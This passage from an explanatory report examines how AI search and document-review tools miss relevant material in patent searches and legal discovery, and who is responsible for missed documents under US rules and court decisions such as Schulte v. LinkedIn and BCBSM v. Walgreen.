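At the end of a search, ip-search checks which of the documents it delivers to the client were already in the AI results. The check takes little effort and uses real searches, but it can't count documents that both the tool and the expert missed.

Suppose there are 20 relevant documents and the AI list contains 12 of them. If the expert finds four more and delivers 16, the tool appears to have found 75% (12/16), but it found only 60% (12/20). If the expert is satisfied with the list and finds only one more, the tool appears to have found 92% (12/13). The tool's apparent success rate therefore rises when the expert searches less. The white paper acknowledges part of this problem, noting that searchers pay more attention to suggestions from a better tool.

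### Whether a result list makes people search less

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on a computer's suggestions instead of checking for oneself. One form is failing to notice something because the computer didn't flag it. In a search, this would mean stopping early because the list of results looks complete.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, while those without it responded 97% of the time. The size of the effect may be quite different in patent searching, because the students could see the instruments throughout, while a patent searcher has no display showing the missing document.

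No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether an AI result list makes patent or legal searchers search less or miss more documents. The closest evidence comes from studies of other questions, such as the Mallinckrodt review, in which an expert changed ten labels after reading the tool's reasons. People do respond to a tool's suggestions, then, but this expert was judging documents, not looking for more.

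In a 2024 USPTO test described by GAO, some examiners decided on an application before reading the applicant's list of references. About 93% didn't change their decision after reading it. The lists may have contained nothing better than what the examiners had already found, or the examiners may have been reluctant to reopen a decision. Another group also searched before reading the list, so the test doesn't show what happens when examiners read a list first, as ASAP! allows them to do.

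There is also some evidence against the worry. The examiners who complained that AI tools made their work take longer were presumably not using them to cut a search short. The experts at ip-search also continue with other methods after receiving the AI results, although their service promotes this as a selling point.

An AI list can also improve results even if it makes people search less. Suppose examiners working alone find the best document 60% of the time, and the list contains it 30% of the time. If examiners always recognise it on the list, they do worse with the list only if they find the best document in fewer than 43% of the remaining cases, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.43 is about 0.6. Documents missing from the list are probably harder to find. If examiners working alone would find 51% of them, a drop of about eight percentage points would cancel the tool's benefit.

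An experiment could measure any drop in how often examiners find a relevant document after seeing an AI list that omits it. The researchers would choose applications with a known document that defeats the main claim and remove that document from the AI list. Half the examiners would see the list before searching, and the other half would search without it. If 40% of the examiners who saw the list found the document, compared with 60% of those who didn't, about 95 searches in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

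About 190 searches at ten hours each would take 1,900 hours. The USPTO has a research unit of 36 experienced examiners who could do them all with five or six searches each.

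## Who answers for a missed document

Under US law, a lawyer or searcher who misses a document has not necessarily done anything wrong. Courts mostly look at how careful the search was and what the searcher had promised. Nobody can complain about a missed document until someone finds it, which may never happen.

### A reasonable search

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits these demands to what is proportional to the case, given the money at stake, the likely value of the documents and the burden of finding them. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer must sign each response to certify that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe it complies with the rules. If a certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the court must sanction the lawyer, the client or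 both. Neither rule sets a minimum for recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds.

Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, applied these rules to technology-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a case with more than three million emails. The plaintiffs argued that a lawyer who relied on such software couldn't certify that the production was complete. Peck replied that no lawyer could honestly certify this in a case that size, whatever the method, and that Rule 26(g) doesn't require it for documents produced on request. His opinion was the first by a US court to approve technology-assisted review. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) quotes his assurance that lawyers need no longer worry about being the "guinea pig".

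The targets that judges and parties use don't all measure the same thing. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), according to the law firm Sidley, the two sides disagreed about whether to test a search by recall or by elusion, and about how much statistical confidence to require. eDiscovery Today's *In An Epic of Dysfunctional Discovery, Court Suggests TAR* (2025) describes another case, in which a judge recommended a "95% accuracy rate". Taken literally, that is a poor target, because if 5% of the documents are responsive, a program that discards everything is 95% accurate.

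### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* reported that no authority had declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are responsive. Six months later, that kind of review came up in an antitrust suit by subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service.

On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings. It planned to run these on its employees' files and then use Relativity's aiR on the documents that matched. When the plaintiffs asked for details, LinkedIn replied that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final decision on whether a document was responsive, and that people would check samples from each category. aiR had 204,444 documents to review.

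The plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* asked the court to stop LinkedIn from filtering with keywords, to make it run aiR on all the files of 19 employees, and to make it disclose its elusion estimates, error rate and number of human checkers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order signed on June 30 and filed on July 1.

The plaintiffs objected to the filter because it could remove responsive documents before aiR read them. That risk is real whenever one step of a search feeds another. But according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), Beeler noted that the plaintiffs had neither objected to the list of strings when they received it nor shown that any string was too narrow. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so running aiR on everything would have meant processing and hosting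 several terabytes. Beeler told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if the sides couldn't agree on changes.

Beeler refused the request for the figures for two reasons. First, an earlier order on electronic documents required each side to disclose only that it intended to use technology-assisted review, and LinkedIn had done so. Second, the request was "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side had searched. Courts allow this only if the requesting party can point to a specific deficiency, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents under review.

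In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. Beeler accepted this use but didn't have to rule on it, because the plaintiffs never challenged that part of the plan. The order doesn't bind other courts.

### Showing a deficiency without the figures

The problem with the second refusal is that only the producing party holds the data needed to measure elusion, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out. The plaintiffs have to show that something is missing before they can see the figures that would best show it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe the same problem for a reader, who can't judge what a search missed from its results alone.

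Cost, the usual defence, is a strong argument against running aiR on terabytes of files but a much weaker one against disclosing a few numbers. LinkedIn was already having people check samples of the documents aiR had rejected, so reporting how many of those sampled were responsive would have taken very little work.

The larger burden would be the disputes that followed. The plaintiffs could challenge how LinkedIn drew the sample, how its lawyers labelled each document and what "responsive" meant, and the court would have to settle each challenge. Toal and colleagues defend the traditional view that the party producing the documents is best placed to decide how to search its own data. Forced disclosure could also discourage lawyers from measuring elusion at all, since they would have to give the other side any bad result.

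The other defence is the producing lawyer's duty under Rule 26(g). ComplexDiscovery argues that when nobody reads most of the documents, the "reasonable inquiry" consists of designing the prompt, sampling the results and keeping records. A lawyer whose sample shows many missed documents should not sign until the team has fixed the problem. But that lawyer works for the side whose case the missed documents may hurt, and no one on the other side sees the sample.

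In *Da Silva Moore*, the defendant had agreed to show its opponents the non-privileged documents used to train the software, and Peck wrote that this openness made the method easier to approve. A tool that learns from a prompt has no training documents to show. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues say in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (2026) that it is still unclear whether courts will order parties to disclose prompts or the model's written reasons.

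Elusion figures for aiR would not have resolved the plaintiffs' complaint about the keywords, because they come from a sample of the documents that aiR rejected, and aiR never received the documents that the keywords left out. Testing the keywords requires a separate sample of those excluded documents.

Beeler's decision was reasonable on the facts before her, because the plaintiffs had agreed to an order that required little disclosure and had offered no evidence of a gap. As a general rule, though, the specific-deficiency test protects careless reviews as well as careful ones. Courts could require the producing party to disclose the size of the elusion sample and the number of responsive documents in it, without requiring disclosure of the rest of the process.

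The cost of machine review may also change the argument about filtering. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 23 respondents gave per-document prices for both generative AI review and review by lawyers working on site, and 18 of them put AI in a lower price band. The survey had only 47 responses, and a lower price for reading doesn't reduce the cost of processing and hosting the files. Still, a judge who hears the same request in a few years may find the burden smaller.

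### The Walgreens case

A party can sometimes find a gap without the other side's figures. In *BCBSM v. Walgreen*, health insurers sued the pharmacy chain Walgreens for fraud. The insurers trained an older kind of review software and applied it to nearly three million documents. In August 2022 they told the court that their production was substantially complete, although they had handed over fewer than 18,000 documents.

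*Court Applies Rule 37(a)(5)(A) Fee-Shifting for Discovery Deficiencies* (Boehning and Toal, 2026) explains how Walgreens proved otherwise. Some of the same insurers had produced about 140,000 responsive documents in a similar case against CVS, another pharmacy chain. Walgreens identified documents from that case that it hadn't received, and the insurers admitted that their software had scored them below the cut-off, which was 64 points according to eDiscovery Today's *Deficient Productions Due to Flawed TAR Approach Leads to Sanctions* (2026).

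The insurers then produced more than 280,000 further documents. The court appointed Maura Grossman, who co-developed continuous active learning, to investigate. Under a plan she supervised, Walgreens labelled samples and the insurers retrained their software on the labels. The retrained software found another 77,003 responsive documents. The production that the insurers had called substantially complete contained less than 5% of what they eventually found.

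In September 2025, the court ordered the insurers to pay what Walgreens had spent on its motion to compel production, later set at nearly $400,000. Walgreens had asked for $4.1 million to cover the remedial work. The court refused to dismiss the insurers' claims or impose other severe penalties. It blamed the insurers' conduct as well as the software, because they had narrowed their definition of a responsive document partway through, made arithmetic mistakes, and left more than 500,000 excluded documents without human review. Wood (2026) reports in *Late Emails Undercut BCBS Pricing Suit, Walgreens Says* that Walgreens asked for another sanction in July 2026 over emails it says one insurer failed to produce.

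Walgreens could show a specific deficiency because another lawsuit had already brought out many of the documents, an advantage few parties have. A 2020 New York decision summarised by eDiscovery Law suggests looking for obvious gaps in the production and questioning witnesses under oath. But witnesses can't describe an email that everyone has forgotten, and the rules normally limit how many can be questioned. In the LinkedIn case, the plaintiffs wanted to exceed that limit. *Ten depositions are too few for this case* (Berman, 2026) reports that on July 17 the court considered ten depositions too few but 27 too many.

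### Other orders since July 2026

The day after Beeler's order was filed, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson of the same district took a different approach in *FTC v. Uber*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suspected that Uber was defining responsive documents too narrowly, because Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10% of the documents they read as responsive. Uber replied that its search terms were broad. Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data", according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). He ordered Uber to hand over 300 randomly chosen documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive when they began training the software.

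A sample of that size can reveal a serious problem. Suppose the reviewers marked 100 of every 1,000 training documents responsive, but 5% of the other 900 were also responsive. The reviewers would have found 100 responsive documents and missed 45, a recall of 69%. The FTC could expect to see about 15 of these mistakes in its sample of 300.

Hixson refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85% only because Uber had to finish its production 11 days later, so the ruling doesn't establish that 75% is good enough. Hixson's ruling also doesn't directly contradict *Schulte*, because it concerned software trained on human decisions. But Hixson ordered disclosure to find out whether there was a deficiency, while Beeler wanted evidence of a deficiency first.

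Parties can also agree to much more than a court would order. In *James v. Cerebras*, on July 7, a third magistrate judge in the district approved an agreement on the use of AI in document review. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists the terms. Each side must disclose its prompts, report any change to them within three business days, and say which kinds of file the AI can't read. Each side must also sample the documents the AI rejected, and the parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%. *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026), an analysis republished by ACEDS, an association of discovery professionals, concludes from the two cases that parties should negotiate for such figures at the start.

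A review can meet a limit on elusion and still have low recall, as in Ahmadia and colleagues' example. Each side would therefore also need to know how many responsive documents the other's review found.

In the most recent ruling, from November 2026, a federal judge in Connecticut upheld an order that an environmental group disclose the prompts its expert's team had used in preparing her report. The expert had testified that the team used AI "as a sieve" to pick out documents that might be relevant. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), the judge considered those prompts part of the basis for the expert's opinions, which the rules require her to disclose. The group had not kept a complete record of them. Lawyers who use AI to choose which documents to produce follow different rules, so the decision doesn't give the LinkedIn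 plaintiffs what they wanted.

### Missed court decisions

A lawyer's duty to tell a court about decisions against their client depends on what the lawyer knows. The American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rule 3.3, which most states follow in some form, covers controlling decisions that the lawyer knows to be directly adverse and that the other side hasn't cited. In the mousetrap example, suppose the customer sues and the maker's lawyer cites *Adams* to ask the court to dismiss the case as filed too late. If that lawyer has never heard of *Reyes*, leaving it out doesn't break the rule.

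Lawyers must still be competent, and under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support. ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the existing ethics rules to generative AI. It advises lawyers to check a tool's output before filing it with a court and to correct errors, including any failure to cite controlling authority. The opinion is advisory because state courts and bars set the binding rules.

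Opinion 512 also says that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts may not need to read them all after testing the tool on some and finding the summaries accurate. Such testing is less useful for legal research, because a tool that did well on 50 earlier questions may still have missed *Reyes* this time.

Courts mostly punish AI errors that they can see. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a federal judge who removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts case for relying on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings. The judge also ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented quotations. It awarded the opposing lawyers nothing, partly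 because they hadn't noticed the fake quotations either.

New rules have the same focus. Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026) describes a California law, effective January 2027, on lawyers' personal verification of the citations they file. *Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger* explains that Florida has amended its court rules to make the person who signs a filing responsible for accurate citations. Both rules should reduce the number of invented cases, but neither would uncover *Reyes*, because every citation in the answer that omitted it was correct.

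A client harmed by a missed case can sue the lawyer for malpractice. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a $100,000 award against a divorce lawyer who failed to research whether his client had a claim to her husband's retirement benefits. The court expected lawyers to find rules that standard research techniques would readily turn up. A lawyer who relied on one AI answer and skipped the citator and the legal encyclopedia might well fail that test. The lawyer would have a better defence if the missed case was obscure.

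The client must also prove that missing the document caused a loss, usually by showing that the original case would have succeeded. The mousetrap customer would have to find out about *Reyes*, then prove that the maker hid the defect and that the trap caused the injury. A customer who accepted the advice that it was too late to sue might never learn of the mistake.

### What patent applicants must disclose

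In the United States, patent applicants don't have to search for prior art. Under the patent office's Rule 56, the inventors, their lawyers and others closely involved in an application must disclose information they know is material to whether the claims are patentable. An inventor who hasn't searched may therefore have nothing to disclose.

Akopyan (2026) writes in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* that an AI conversation can create a duty to disclose because of the information it shows the applicant. If a chatbot shows the mousetrap's inventor an old patent on a trap with all four parts, the inventor must report that patent, just as if they had found it any other way.

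The outcome is less clear if the old patent was 60th in a list and the inventor stopped reading at the 20th result. Rule 56 covers what people know, and an unread result is weak evidence of knowledge. Someone who saw the title and deliberately avoided opening the patent is in a worse position. A court can make the whole patent unenforceable as a penalty. Since *Therasense v. Becton Dickinson* (2011), however, the challenger generally has to prove both that the office would have refused a claim if it had known of the document and that the applicant meant to deceive it.

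An applicant who sends the office everything the tool returned, to be safe, shifts the reading to an examiner who may already be short of time and who may miss the one important patent among 200 others. In its 2024 guidance on AI tools, the office tells applicants' representatives to review such lists before filing them. Since January 2025 it has also charged extra for lists of more than 50 documents.

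### Clearance opinions and vendors' terms

A clearance opinion is a lawyer's written judgment about whether a planned product infringes other people's patents. The lawyer analyses a particular version of the product against the patents that a particular search found, in named countries and up to a certain date. The opinion usually concludes only that none of those patents has a valid claim covering the product, though clients may read it as a promise that the product is safe to sell. Pentalpha's lawyer, for instance, analysed 26 patents, and the conclusion did not cover SEB's.

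A careful opinion states these limits. An opinion on the mousetrap would include a drawing of it, since adding or removing a part could change the answer. It would list the databases, queries and classification codes used, and state that the search couldn't cover unpublished applications. It would also specify who may rely on the opinion and when to repeat the search.

If the searcher used AI, the opinion should also include the tool's name and version, the text of the query, and the number of results someone read. A client learns very little from "We searched with AI and found nothing" and more from "We read the first 100 results," especially if the client knows how much such tools missed at that depth in tests like PatEx-Bench.

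Software vendors usually accept very little of the risk. Under their standard terms, they commonly provide the service "as is", do not promise complete results, and exclude liability for lost profits. Many also limit any claim to the fees paid over the previous year. If Pentalpha had relied on a $20,000-a-year tool under a contract with such a limit, a successful claim against the vendor would have recovered less than half a percent of the $4.65 million royalty. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, and courts may refuse to enforce a limit in cases of fraud or gross negligence.

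US lawyers have less freedom to limit their liability. Under ABA Model Rule 1.8(h), a lawyer can't agree with a client in advance to limit malpractice liability unless another lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. But lawyers may limit the work they take on if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. For example, an engagement letter can say that the lawyer will analyse only the patents supplied by the client's search firm. If the search firm's AI tool then misses a patent, the lawyer may still have done everything promised, leaving the client to bear most of the loss.

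That makes it important to agree on who checks the search. Duane Morris' *AI in Patent Prosecution* warns that a neatly formatted AI report may receive less scrutiny than a manual search. As the paper suggests, malpractice claims traceable to gaps in AI searches would support the sceptics, but a lack of claims would be poor evidence that the tools work. A claim requires someone to discover the missed patent, trace the loss to the search, and find a defendant whose contract doesn't exclude liability.
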